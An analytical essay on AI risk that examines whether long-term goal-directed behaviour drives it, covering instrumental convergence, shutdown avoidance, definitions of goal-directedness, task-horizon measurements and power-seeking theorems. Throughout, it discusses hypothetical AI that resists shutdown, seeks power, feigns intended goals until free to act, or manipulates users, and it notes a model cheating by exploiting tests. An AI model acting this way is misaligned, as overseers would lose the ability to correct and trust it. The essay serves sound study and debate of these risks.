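# Is long-term goal-directed behaviour the main reason for concern about AI?

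## What is the concern about long-term goal-directed AI?

Behaviour is goal-directed if an observer can predict it in new situations by asking what would best achieve some goal. A strong chess program behaves this way within its game, where a spectator can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves. Proponents of one well-known argument about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) expect future systems to behave this way in the world at large, with goals that reach far into the future. They argue that if such a system is capable enough and its goal is even slightly wrong, it will come to work against people.

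If all serious worry about AI rests on the expectation that AI systems will have long-term goals, then anyone who doubts this should worry a good deal less, and research into getting those goals right may address a problem that never comes up. But there may be other reasons for concern, which hold whether or not AI systems have goals of their own. In that case, doubting that AI systems will have long-term goals would remove only one reason for concern.

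### The Misspecified Goal argument

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave the argument its name in 2018. In his version, a very intelligent system will be able to plan far ahead for its goals, and if those goals are even slightly off, the system will turn adversarial. He described this as a concern about long-term goal-directed behaviour. Spelled out, the reasoning has five steps:

1. People build AI systems that are far more capable than they are.
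2. Such a system pursues some goal over the long term.
3. The goal differs, perhaps only slightly, from what people want.
4. The system therefore has reason to gain power and resources, and to stop people from switching it off or changing its goal.
5. Because it is more capable than the people who would resist it, it succeeds.

Shah doubted Step 2, the premise about long-term goal-directed behaviour, but mostly accepted the rest. In the discussion under his essay, he wrote that he agreed with the argument as applied to an AI that does have goals. He questioned the step from great intelligence to goals. People tend to explain anything clever that they do not understand by supposing that it is pursuing a goal, and he suspected that the argument might be persuasive because of this habit. He did not think anyone would defend the argument if it were put that simply.

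The person who named the argument also set aside the other arguments for working on AI risk, remarking in passing that he found some of them more compelling.

When a reader asked for a citation, Shah replied that he had looked briefly and found no good one. He was reconstructing what he had heard in conversation, particularly from people who shared the outlook of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned about superintelligent AI. The following January, in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, Shah (2019) wrote that he too had overlooked the premise. He had entered the field believing that the task was to give an AI the right utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes for it to maximise. The authors he had read assumed that any superintelligent agent would maximise such a function over the long-term future. They seldom stated this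 assumption but drew inferences from it, so readers could easily fail to notice and question it.

Shah denied that a superintelligent system has to be goal-directed, but he still thought it quite likely that one would be by default, because goal-directed systems are economically efficient.

### The same premise in later versions

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, set out what she took to be the standard case for existential risk from AI, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad. She too drew largely on conversations. Her outline has three steps:

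1. Any given superhuman AI system is likely to be goal-directed. Goal-directed systems are worth money, training may produce them even when nobody intends it, and "coherence arguments" (on which an agent with inconsistent choices does worse by its own lights) suggest that a partly goal-directed system may become more so.
2. The outcomes these systems aim for will probably be about as bad, for people, as an empty universe. Harmless goals that are also useful are hard to find, harmful ones that are useful for a while are easy to find, and nobody knows how to give a powerful system any particular goal.
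3. If most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because the systems could take control of it, either quickly or by slowly accumulating power.

Grace's first premise is Shah's step 2, and the rest of the argument concerns systems that already have goals. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) argues in the same order that artificial superintelligence is very likely to show goal-oriented behaviour, that it is very likely to pursue the wrong goals, and that building it with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous. MIRI's researchers barely separate goal-oriented behaviour from capability. They hold that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same thing as behaving in a goal-oriented way.

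People who share this outline of the argument still reach different conclusions. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90 percent if governments do not respond soon and aggressively. Grace, after listing the gaps she saw in the argument, thought existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern but could not see how anyone would come to find it overwhelmingly likely.

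One of her tests was to run the argument again with corporations in place of AI systems. Corporations pursue goals, their goals are not those of humanity, and they seek power. They cause real trouble, yet people do not generally consider them an existential threat. A defender can answer that corporations are made up of humans, or are not smart enough, or not coherent enough. Fair enough, but then the danger lies in those further properties, and the argument about AI has to show that AI will have them. Goal-directedness in the loose sense in which a supermarket chain has it will not do. (What sense would do is a question in its own right.)

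### How a goal can be wrong

In the simplest case, an AI's instructions leave something out. Grace gives the example of an AI whose only objective is to maximise a company's revenue. It might serve the company well for a time, then pursue revenue in ways that blatantly harmed society once it had gathered enough influence. Writing in Scientific American, the computer scientist Stuart Russell quoted an older warning that people should make certain a machine's purpose is the one they actually want.

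MIRI considers choosing the right goal, or "outer alignment", the lesser of two problems. The greater is "inner alignment", which means getting the chosen goal into the system at all. Engineers train a neural network on how it behaves rather than writing goals into it, so it may end up pursuing a proxy that happened to go along with good scores. MIRI compares this with natural selection, which shaped humans to leave descendants and gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. If MIRI is right, the AI's goal may be more than "slightly misspecified" and bear little relation to anything the developers had in mind.

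More intelligence would not obviously correct the mistake. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defended his "orthogonality thesis", that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A system could be highly skilled in this sense and use that skill only to calculate the decimals of pi.

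Grace questions the word "slightly". Human beings also differ in their values, so an AI's goals must be able to differ somewhat from any one person's values without doing more harm than other people's values do. She thinks training might produce a system whose goals are that close. She compares this to image generation, where a model trained on a great many faces almost never leaves out the nose, though a child drawing from memory might. This is a good reply if training produces a slightly inaccurate copy of human values, but it doesn't address a system with quite different goals that pretends to have the intended ones until it is free to act. Grace grants that such a system's values could be arbitrarily far from human ones.

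### Why a wrong goal would set a system against people

The argument that an AI with a wrong goal could come into conflict with people, rather than merely be useless, relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give reason to seek the same means. Russell (2017) illustrated this on a lecture slide: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." A robot whose only task is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch even if it has no fear of death or survival instinct, because it can't fetch coffee once somebody has switched it off.

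Russell later reduced the point to a toy model in an online debate with the AI researcher Yann LeCun and others, quoted in the forum post *Fetch The Coffee!*. The agent's only reward, worth 1, comes from delivering the coffee. A human may switch the agent off along the way, with probability *p*, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The agent's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it, so pressing is better for any *p* above zero. Russell called this a simple mathematical observation, and within the model it is. But in the model, pressing the button doesn't reduce the agent's reward. If it reduced the reward by *c*, the agent would gain by pressing only when *p* was greater than *c*.

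Bostrom's general thesis is that some means would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discussed five:

- staying in operation, since an agent that still exists can go on working for its goal
- keeping its present goal, since an agent with a new goal will do nothing for the old one
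- improving its own reasoning
- better technology
- more resources

Nick Bostrom argued that an agent whose goal "extends some way into the future" has a reason to preserve itself. How much it gains by doing so depends partly on how far into the future the goal extends. Bostrom also disliked Steve Omohundro's use of the word "drives" for such tendencies. He noted that people file tax returns to avoid trouble that could interfere with their other goals, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to file them.

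*Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds speed and control to the list. A plan that takes a week leaves less time for things to go wrong than one that takes a century, and a plan is more dependable if no one else has to make important decisions in it. MIRI argues that for a system trying to move a ball up a hill, a person in the way is an obstacle just as a wall is, and so is a person who proposes to give the system a different goal.

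It is clearer that these incentives exist than how strong they would be. Bostrom allowed that an agent without an easy way to acquire resources, or one facing rivals of similar power, may find that gathering more is not worth the effort. Grace makes the same point about human goals. She would like some good romance, and controlling the universe would in principle help, but gaining control would be so hard that the idea is laughable. In the coffee model, her *c* is enormous. The argument requires *c* to fall so far for advanced AI that seizing power goes from a ridiculous plan to the best one, and she regards whether it would as an open empirical question. Several researchers have tried to formalise the tendency to seek power, but David Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* disputes what their theorems establish.

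### A source of risk, the largest source, or the only one

Accepting all five steps leaves open how much of the danger from AI they account for. If the steps are plausible, that is enough to call long-term goal-directed AI a source of risk. Calling it the largest source also requires estimating other dangers, such as deliberate misuse or a gradual loss of human influence, and finding them smaller, while calling it the only source requires showing that they are negligible. Writers often switch between these claims without saying so, and a phrase like "the case for AI risk" makes this easy to do.

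A rough calculation shows why it matters which of them is true. Let *g* be the probability that advanced AI pursues long-term goals, *r* the probability of catastrophe if it does, and *o* the probability of catastrophe by other routes. When *g* × *r* and *o* are both small, the total probability of catastrophe is about *g* × *r* + *o*. With invented figures of 80 percent for *g*, 10 percent for *r* and 8 percent for *o*, the total is 16 percent. If new evidence halved *g*, the total would fall by a quarter, to 12 percent. If there were no other routes to catastrophe, the same evidence would halve the total, from 8 percent to 4 percent.

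Grace published her essay on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group. The group's wiki lists a version of her outline as one of the arguments for existential risk from AI. Its inclusion there is consistent with the modest claim but isn't evidence for or against the stronger ones.

Shah's estimate of the risk from goal-directed AI is easy to mistake for an estimate of all risk from AI. In August 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he gave an extremely rough 90 percent chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by "adversarially optimizing against humans", even without extra effort from the people then working to protect the long-term future. Part of his reason was that he did not expect future systems to divide neatly into a goal and an intelligence that serves it, as the crispest arguments for risk assume they will. He first said that all the arguments seemed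 to assume this, then corrected himself because he had forgotten the possibility that AI systems slowly replace humans until humans lose control of the future, which he said "still seems totally possible". His 90 percent does not cover that possibility, so the remaining 10 percent is a guess about AI systems that work against people in pursuit of their own goals, not an estimate of the whole risk from AI.

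## What must "goal-directed" mean for the argument to work?

The Misspecified Goal argument relies on instrumental convergence, so a definition of "goal-directed" helps the argument only if any system that fits the definition has a reason to gain power. There are many definitions. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria, divides goal-directed behaviour into intentionality, goal complexity, goal execution, resilience and adaptation, and then subdivides intentionality. Decision theory offers a more precise definition, but a system can fit it without having a reason to gain power.

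### Maximising expected utility

An expected utility maximiser assigns a number, called a utility, to every outcome. It takes the action with the highest average utility across its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Coherence arguments seem to imply that every very intelligent system is an expected utility maximiser. People are unlikely to catch a far more intelligent agent making inconsistent choices, so it should look like a maximiser to them. Many people consider such maximisers dangerous.

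In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah let the reasoning stand up to the last sentence. He denied that anything dangerous follows, because any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. An agent's policy is the complete list of what it would do after each possible history of events. For any policy, define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

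The agent scores 1 at every step and no other policy does as well, so the agent maximises U perfectly.

A robot that only twitches can be described as maximising a utility function U that gives one point per twitch. Over ten steps it scores 10. If it used step three to disable its off switch, it would score 9, so twitching is the best it can do. But if somebody is going to switch it off after step five, twitching scores 5 and disabling the switch scores 9, so the robot seems to have a motive for self-preservation. This result comes from the choice of U, since the robot itself hasn't changed. If U instead gives no points after the first departure from the twitching policy, disabling the switch scores only 2, for the twitches before it, while twitching still scores 5. Shah had assumed an agent that never stops running, and he accepted this refinement when a commenter raised it.

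A robot that tries to twitch as much as possible would be a different machine, and Shah agreed that a superintelligent one would be a threat. The plain twitcher could be a random number generator connected to some motors. It maximises expected utility perfectly and has no reason to gain power. Grace (2021) put the general point in terms of danger: some behaviour poses no dire risk to humanity, so a concept of goal-directedness that fits any behaviour cannot imply AI risk. (Whether coherence nonetheless pushes systems that already have preferences towards goals, as AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) suggests, is a separate matter.)

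One might object that the robot isn't intelligent. Shah replied that it could contain an excellent model of the world that has no influence on its movements. He fully agreed that nobody would build such a robot. But objecting that nobody would build it relies on facts about what people build, and no longer on the mathematics of rational choice.

### Outcomes and histories

The construction works because U ranks whole histories, including the agent's own actions. In an example from AI Impacts, somebody prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. This person will pay a little to swap an apple for a quince, a little more to swap the quince for a pear, and more again to get the apple back. If they care only about how much fruit and money they end up with, they have made a mistake. But if they enjoy trading fruit in circles, their preference is about the whole history,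 and the trades gave them what they wanted. An observer who allows for preferences like that can never show, from behaviour alone, that anyone has chosen badly.

Preferences about outcomes also tend to favour keeping control. Suppose a controller sends three commands to a robot arm, each either "left" or "right". If the first command is "left", the arm's power cable comes loose and the other two commands do nothing, so only one outcome is possible. If the first command is "right", the cable stays in and the other two commands can produce four different outcomes. If every ranking of these five outcomes is equally likely, there is a four in five chance that the top-ranked outcome requires keeping the cable in. With ten further commands instead of two, the chance rises to 1,024 in 1,025.

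Now suppose the ranking covers whole histories, including commands that have no effect. There are four histories with the cable out and four with it in, so keeping the cable in has no general advantage, and adding more commands doesn't change that. Turner and his colleagues have proved much more general results of this kind, which are among the power-seeking theorems that Thorstad examines. The count doesn't predict what an AI will do, because nobody chooses an AI's goals by ordering outcomes at random.

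Whether a slightly misspecified utility function leads to catastrophe also depends on what the function ranks. Shah imagined a function that gives some histories 1 and the rest 0, and that wrongly gives 1 to a history in which he needlessly stubs his toe. That small error results in a sore toe. A small error can be catastrophic only if it concerns something much broader, such as whether people care that their experiences reflect reality, and functions that can be wrong in that way already describe goals.

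Defining a goal-directed agent as one with preferences over snapshots of the world at a moment leaves out preferences about how a situation came about. People have such preferences. They care whether an election was honest or rigged, even if the same party ends up in office. Shah raised the same objection, and saw no reason to assume that an AI would have preferences only over snapshots. He made an exception for systems that maximise a utility function somebody has explicitly represented. Such a function must be fairly simple, and he expected simple ones to produce goal-directed behaviour most of the time.

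### Search, and behaviour in new situations

Another natural candidate definition is that a system is goal-directed if it searches through possible actions and picks the one that scores best on some measure. Shah considered this neither necessary nor sufficient. An agent that searched for the action whose name begins with the letter "A" would meet this definition, but it would acquire resources only if someone had labelled that option "acquire". And many people are goal-directed although, as far as he could see, their brains contain no built-in goal against which they check each action.

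He preferred to ask what happens when circumstances change, and used two players of noughts and crosses to explain why. One uses minimax, which means it works through every possible continuation of the game, assumes the opponent will always make the best reply, and picks the move that leaves it best off. The other looks up its moves in a table that covers every position. If the table contains the moves minimax would choose, the two players are indistinguishable over any number of games.

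Then someone reverses the rules, so that three in a row loses. The minimax player works through the continuations under the new rules and still plays perfectly. The lookup-table player keeps making the moves that used to win, and loses to any halfway competent opponent. Under the old rules, we could predict both players equally well by assuming they were trying to win, but under the new rules that assumption predicts only the minimax player. This is why Shah's criterion is whether a goal predicts behaviour in new situations. The same reasoning applies to the coffee-fetching robot, because the claim that it would disable its off switch is a prediction about a situation it may never have encountered.

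The criterion needs some limit on what counts as a goal, because "make the moves in this table" predicts the lookup-table player perfectly under any rules. Shah wanted to count aims like human well-being and exclude ones like "follow this policy", but admitted that he didn't know how to draw the line in theory. One respondent proposed calling a system goal-directed if assuming it has a goal is the simplest way to predict it. The twitching robot doesn't count, because a program that prints "twitch" over and over is much shorter than one that models the whole universe and then works out that the robot most prefers the history with those twitches. A chess program does count, because for most purposes it is easier to predict its moves by asking what would win than by tracing its code by hand.

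The rule sorts these cases well, but "cheapest" depends on who is doing the predicting.

 

Shah answered that many of his relatives treat their laptops as if they were pursuing some goal, and that this may be the best model of a laptop they have, but they needn't worry that the laptops will take over the world. "It has a goal" can mean that assuming a goal gives accurate and precise predictions about the system in all sorts of situations, or that the speaker knows too little about the system to have a better model. A prediction about what the coffee robot does when a hand reaches for its switch deserves weight if "goal" is meant in the first sense. In the second sense, the prediction applies a rough guess to an extreme case, where the guess is least reliable.

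Even on the first reading, the minimax player has no reason to gain power. Its options are the empty squares on a board, and its calculations take no account of the computer it runs on. Its goal could give it such a reason only if the outcomes it ranks, or at least the means it considers, extended beyond the game.

Shah thought power-gathering crucial to the argument but treated it as a consequence of goal-directedness, not its definition, because power helps with a wide variety of goals, so gathering it is little evidence of any particular goal. If goal-directed systems gather power by definition, the step from having a goal to seeking power becomes trivial, and the argument then depends entirely on showing that advanced AI will be goal-directed in a sense that already includes gathering power.

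### Borrowed goals

An assistant may pursue whatever its user currently wants, switching from goal X to goal Y when the user does. Shah had the intuition that such a system was never really directed at X. Unlike an AI with X as its own goal, the assistant has no reason to prevent the switch.

He had offered imitation as an example of an AI that acts in the world without being goal-directed. Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to these debates, wasn't convinced. If an AI imitating a goal-directed person can do what that person would do in situations that never came up in training, it seemingly has to perform the same sort of computation as the person, which makes it goal-directed too. If it can't handle new situations, it seems more like a tool than an agent.

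Shah gave two replies. The first was that people are not entirely goal-directed, so an AI that faithfully imitated a person wouldn't be either. He thought this alone showed that such an AI is possible. His second reply was that a goal taken from somebody else in the right way should count differently, because the AI would lack the usual instrumental goals. He conceded that "goal-directed" might be the wrong word for the property he meant, and that "pursues a goal that is not defined in terms of someone else's goal" might be closer.

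The "right way" matters a great deal. Another commenter asked about an AI that learned to imitate its user while the user was pursuing X, and then stopped training. It would probably keep pursuing X after the user had moved on. Shah agreed, and explained that he was thinking of a system that keeps learning from its user. He also wanted it to be uncertain about what the user would do. If it came across a resource it had never seen anyone acquire, it would take the resource if it was confident the user would, and otherwise it would watch or ask.

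An assistant that borrows its user's goal has no reason to resist the user, but it may still seek power on the user's behalf if the user is ambitious. If it instead maximises how satisfied the user appears, it has a fixed goal of its own and might manipulate the user to achieve it. So Wei Dai's objection succeeds against the idea that imitation alone makes a system safe, but it is weaker against the claim that an AI can act capably for people without having a reason to stop them changing its goal.

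### A formal measure

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned the idea of prediction into a number. They started from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps to predict it. Their example is a mouse with a piece of cheese to its left or right, each with probability one half. The calculation goes as follows:

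1. Draw a causal model. The cheese has a position, the mouse moves left or right, and it gets the cheese or it doesn't.
2. Propose a goal by assigning utilities, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
3. Model a mouse with this goal at every level of competence. For each average utility a mouse could achieve, take the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that the model assumes as little as possible beyond the goal. In this example, the probability of a move is proportional to exp(β × expected utility of the move). When β is 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it chooses the better move more and more reliably.
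4. Find the β that best predicts the real mouse. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this model gives to the mouse's moves, minus the same quantity for random guessing.

For a mouse that heads for the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best-fitting β is log 2. The average log probability of its moves is then about −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so it scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum here. A mouse scores 0 if it moves at random or if its movements have no effect on whether it gets the cheese. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the score measures how strongly behaviour depends on the goal, whether or not the behaviour serves that goal.

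When the goal is unknown, the method scores the agent against many utility functions and keeps the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions in a small simulated grid with a cliff and wind. As they made an agent's moves more random, its score fell towards zero. When they enlarged the target area, an optimal agent scored lower for the stated goal, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it.

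The score depends heavily on which variables the investigator treats as possible targets. If these include the agent's own actions, and the range of utility functions is wide enough, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, as in Shah's construction. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving the actions out and scoring the agent on its effects. The twitching robot then scores zero for anything its twitches don't influence. For the same reason, they say, scoring a language model on the text it outputs would not be very insightful. But if the investigator leaves out the system's actual target, the score will be misleadingly low. They add that scores for agents that follow instructions make sense only if the instruction is among the target variables. For example, an assistant that fetches tea for one user and coffee for another may look aimless if the investigator records the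 drinks but not the requests.

The measure also cannot distinguish the two noughts-and-crosses players. They make identical moves under the ordinary rules, so they receive identical scores, which cannot show which of them will cope when the rules change. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their scores describe behaviour in the situations sampled, and leave separating real goals from ones that merely happen to fit to future work. This limits the measure's use in the argument about AI risk, which is mostly about situations nobody has sampled.

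One of their theorems shows that if a system can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, its goal-directedness score must be at least as high for tomorrow as for next week. An investigator therefore needn't wait years to find evidence of goal-directedness. But a system can score high for tomorrow and low for next week, so a high score for tomorrow doesn't show whether it has longer-term goals.

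Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such score can be objective. They replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so pursuing the black hole looks the same as wandering. This is a minor problem for the argument here, since an agent whose choices make no difference to its goal has no reason to gain power for that goal.

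Their complaint about how finely goals are specified is more serious. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it may want to eat now or only to secure the cheese for later. These goals all predict the same run across the grid, but they give the mouse very different reasons to take control of the food supply.

Rajcic and Søgaard also add a second mouse. Each mouse's best move now depends on what the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Advanced AI would act among people and other AI systems, so two mice are a closer comparison than one mouse alone in a grid. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

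MacDermott and colleagues think that reverse-engineering a network's algorithms could one day identify its goals in a way that still holds when circumstances change. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines internal evidence with behavioural tests. Rajcic and Søgaard are doubtful. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This shows that different weights can serve the same goal, but it is weak evidence about what researchers can find in a large model, particularly if they study its activity while it runs rather than its weights.

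### The sense the argument needs

For the Misspecified Goal argument to work, a system must choose actions based on their expected effects on the world. It must prefer some outcomes to others and keep those preferences in unfamiliar situations, including when people try to stop it or give it a different task. It must also be able to recognise and use ways of gaining power. The argument applies to such a system if assuming that it wants a particular outcome accurately predicts what it will do when someone tries to switch it off.

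A system can be goal-directed in this sense without being a textbook rational agent. Its preferences can be somewhat inconsistent, its planning can be mediocre, and it need not contain an explicit utility function. Many people meet the description with respect to their careers. But competence at a task is not enough, and neither is a goal that lasts only as long as the user's interest in it. The same AI might fit the description in some respects and not in others. For example, it might readily give up a task when its user asks but resist anyone else who interferes.

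How strong a reason a system would have to gain power depends on its goals. A system whose only goal is to deliver one cup of coffee in the next five minutes would gain little from seizing a power station.

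## Why does it matter how far ahead an AI's goals reach?

Gaining power usually takes effort first and brings benefits later. The coffee robot's five minutes would be up before it could use the power station, but an AI that wanted people to have coffee for the next thousand years would have plenty of time to benefit. So the Misspecified Goal argument depends on goals that reach far enough ahead for the benefits of power to outweigh the effort of gaining it. That might take decades, or only an afternoon for a very capable system.

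### Three meanings of "long-term"

People who call an AI "long-term" may have any of three things in mind:

- its task horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person
- its planning horizon, how far ahead it works out the consequences of its actions
- its goal horizon, how far into the future the outcomes lie that it acts to bring about

How far ahead a goal reaches can differ from how long a task takes, how far ahead someone plans, and how far ahead they can predict. Planting an oak takes ten minutes, but someone may do it so that their grandchildren have shade. A mason may work on a cathedral for years and care only about each day's pay. A chess program may look only one move ahead and pick the position it rates as giving it the best chance of winning, yet its goal lies at the end of the game. A weather model can forecast ten days ahead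 but has no goal of changing the weather.

The incentive to gain power comes from the goal horizon. The other two horizons affect whether a system with this incentive could act on it successfully. But researchers measure the task horizon most often, and it's easy to infer too much from those measurements.

### What the task horizon measures

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks and gives the same tasks to AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50 percent horizon as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which METR predicts the system will succeed half the time. When METR proposed this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled about every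 seven months since 2019.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, published in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites figures from The Information showing that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It reports that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

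The trend is more reliable than the figure. Most of the human completion times in the new set of tasks are estimates, as Faisal notes. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning a horizon of one 40-hour week into anything from 17 to 92 hours. METR (2026) also found that the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat by exploiting the tests.

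Models also do best on work where a computer can check the answer. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did reach "borderline above the bar" on this task, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that, in the company's own research work, agents succeeded at 46 percent of tasks needing two to four hours of human work and 35 percent of those needing four to eight. Agents therefore failed more often than not even on the two-to-four-hour tasks, which are well short of a day's work.

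We would learn little about a system's goal horizon even from an accurate measure of its task horizon. METR sets the task and scores whether the system completes it, but doesn't test whether the system prefers one outcome over another once the task is finished, or whether it would resist being given a different task halfway through. A system that stopped caring once it submitted its answer would get the same score as one that planned to use the answer in a scheme lasting years. The units can also mislead, because a one-week task is one that would take a person a week, and a machine may need far less time.

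The two horizons might still tend to rise together. Nate Soares of MIRI has argued that systems able to complete long tasks will also tend to want things, but METR's figure can't establish that connection.

### When gaining power pays

Suppose an AI can gain power, such as control of extra computers, by giving up 10 units of reward now. The power then earns it 0.5 extra units at every step. If the AI cares only about the next *n* steps, it gains 0.5 × *n* units for the 10 it gave up, so it comes out ahead only if *n* is greater than 20.

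Many models of decision-making have no fixed end but make later rewards count for less. A discount factor, γ, says how much a reward at the next step is worth compared with the same reward now. With a γ of 0.9, a reward counts for 90 percent of its value one step ahead, 81 percent two steps ahead, and so on. If the power lasts forever, its returns are worth

0.5 × (γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = 0.5 × γ / (1 − γ).

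This exceeds 10 when γ is greater than 20 × (1 − γ), or when γ is greater than 20/21 (about 0.952). An agent at this threshold is not especially patient, since it values a reward 14 steps away about half as much as a reward now.

More generally, if power costs *c* and returns *b* per step, it pays when more than *c*/*b* steps remain or when γ is greater than *c*/(*c* + *b*). Cheaper power and larger returns both shorten the horizon that an agent needs:

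| Cost now | Return per step | Steps that must remain | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | more than 20 | above 0.952 |
| 10 | 2 | more than 5 | above 0.833 |
| 2 | 0.5 | more than 4 | above 0.8 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 is enough | above 0.167 |

This is why no particular number of days or years makes a goal "long-term" in the sense that matters. As AI systems become more capable, power may become easier for them to get and more useful once they have it. The same goal, looking equally far ahead, could then be harmless in a weak system but dangerous in a strong one. The time needed also depends on how fast a system acts. A system that makes one decision a second takes 20 steps in 20 seconds, and if the power it gains becomes useful that quickly, a goal that looks only 20 seconds ahead is enough to give it a reason to seek power.

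A chance of failure, by contrast, means the AI must look further ahead for the attempt to be worthwhile. If the attempt works only half the time and the AI loses 10 whether or not it succeeds, it must look more than 40 steps ahead. If people respond to a failed attempt by shutting the system down, the AI also loses whatever it would have gained by continuing its work.

A longer goal horizon makes power more valuable to an agent and also gives the agent more time to wait for a good moment to seek it. With 25 steps left, an agent facing the original costs can delay its attempt by at most four steps before the attempt stops being worthwhile. An agent that cares about the next century can behave well for years until it has a better chance.

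A long horizon isn't enough by itself, though. If an AI's only goal is for a certain clock to still be ticking in fifty years, and the clock is in good condition, extra power may add almost nothing. Then *b* is close to zero, and multiplying it by fifty years still gives a small number.

Many training algorithms contain a discount factor, but setting it low wouldn't necessarily prevent long-term goals, because the number in the algorithm needn't match how much weight the trained system gives the future. Shah regarded discounting mostly as a hack that keeps sums finite and makes learning more stable, and he did not want to rest an argument against long-term goals on it.

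### The power-seeking theorems

The calculation above assumes that power is useful to the agent. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues, including Shah, tried to prove that it usually is. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, knows where each action leads, receives a reward that depends on its current state, and always chooses optimally. They define a state as giving the agent more power if it can earn more reward from there, on average across many possible reward functions.

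One of their results holds for any discount factor. If one action leaves the agent with a copy of all the options that another action would leave it, plus some others, then at least as many ways of distributing the rewards among the states favour the first action as favour the second. The result requires the environment to have a rather exact symmetry.

The result about shutdown makes a much stronger assumption about time. It applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, which amounts to a discount factor approaching 1. Such agents tend to head for whichever part of the world offers more places to end up, and shutdown offers only one, so they tend to avoid it.

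In a small example, a robot avoids shutdown more often when it is more patient. The robot can either let someone switch it off, and stay off forever, or walk down a corridor to four rooms and stay in any one of them forever. The off state, the corridor and each room have independent random rewards from the same range. If the discount factor γ is close to 0, the robot compares only the off state and the corridor, because those are the two places it could be at the next step, so it avoids shutdown half the time. If γ is close to 1, the corridor hardly matters because the robot is there only briefly. It then compares the off state with the best of the four rooms, and avoids shutdown four times out of five.

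The theorem about shutdown assumes an agent that cares about the distant future and shows what such an agent would tend to do. It therefore can't be evidence that AI systems will have long-term goals.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow doubts that even this shows much. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he imagined drawing an agent's desires at random and asked which choices would then be more likely to be rational. He found a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's present desires, and leave more options for later. He found no such bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources or improving oneself, and concluded that the biases he did find support a prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

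Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reply that Gallow's negative results depend on drawing desires at random from all possible desires, when the relevant question is whether power helps with the goals that future systems will actually have. This reply applies equally to the theorems, which also range over arbitrary reward functions.

The Misspecified Goal argument depends on AI systems pursuing power to the point of disempowering humanity. Thorstad argues that the theorems don't show this, because "power" in the theorems means having more options, or options that are better on average. The robot in the corridor gains power in this sense without making anyone worse off.

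Defenders have relaxed some of the assumptions. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli (2022) dropped the requirement that the agent choose optimally, and derived similar tendencies for a broad class of decision-makers that can be redirected towards different outcomes. Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, found some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. He thought the claim might be of little use for prediction, because it is often impossible to tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing its goals, but he expected it to be more useful for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Thorstad's objection is therefore stronger for ordinary systems than for the vastly superhuman ones that worry MIRI.

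### The case that short goals are safer

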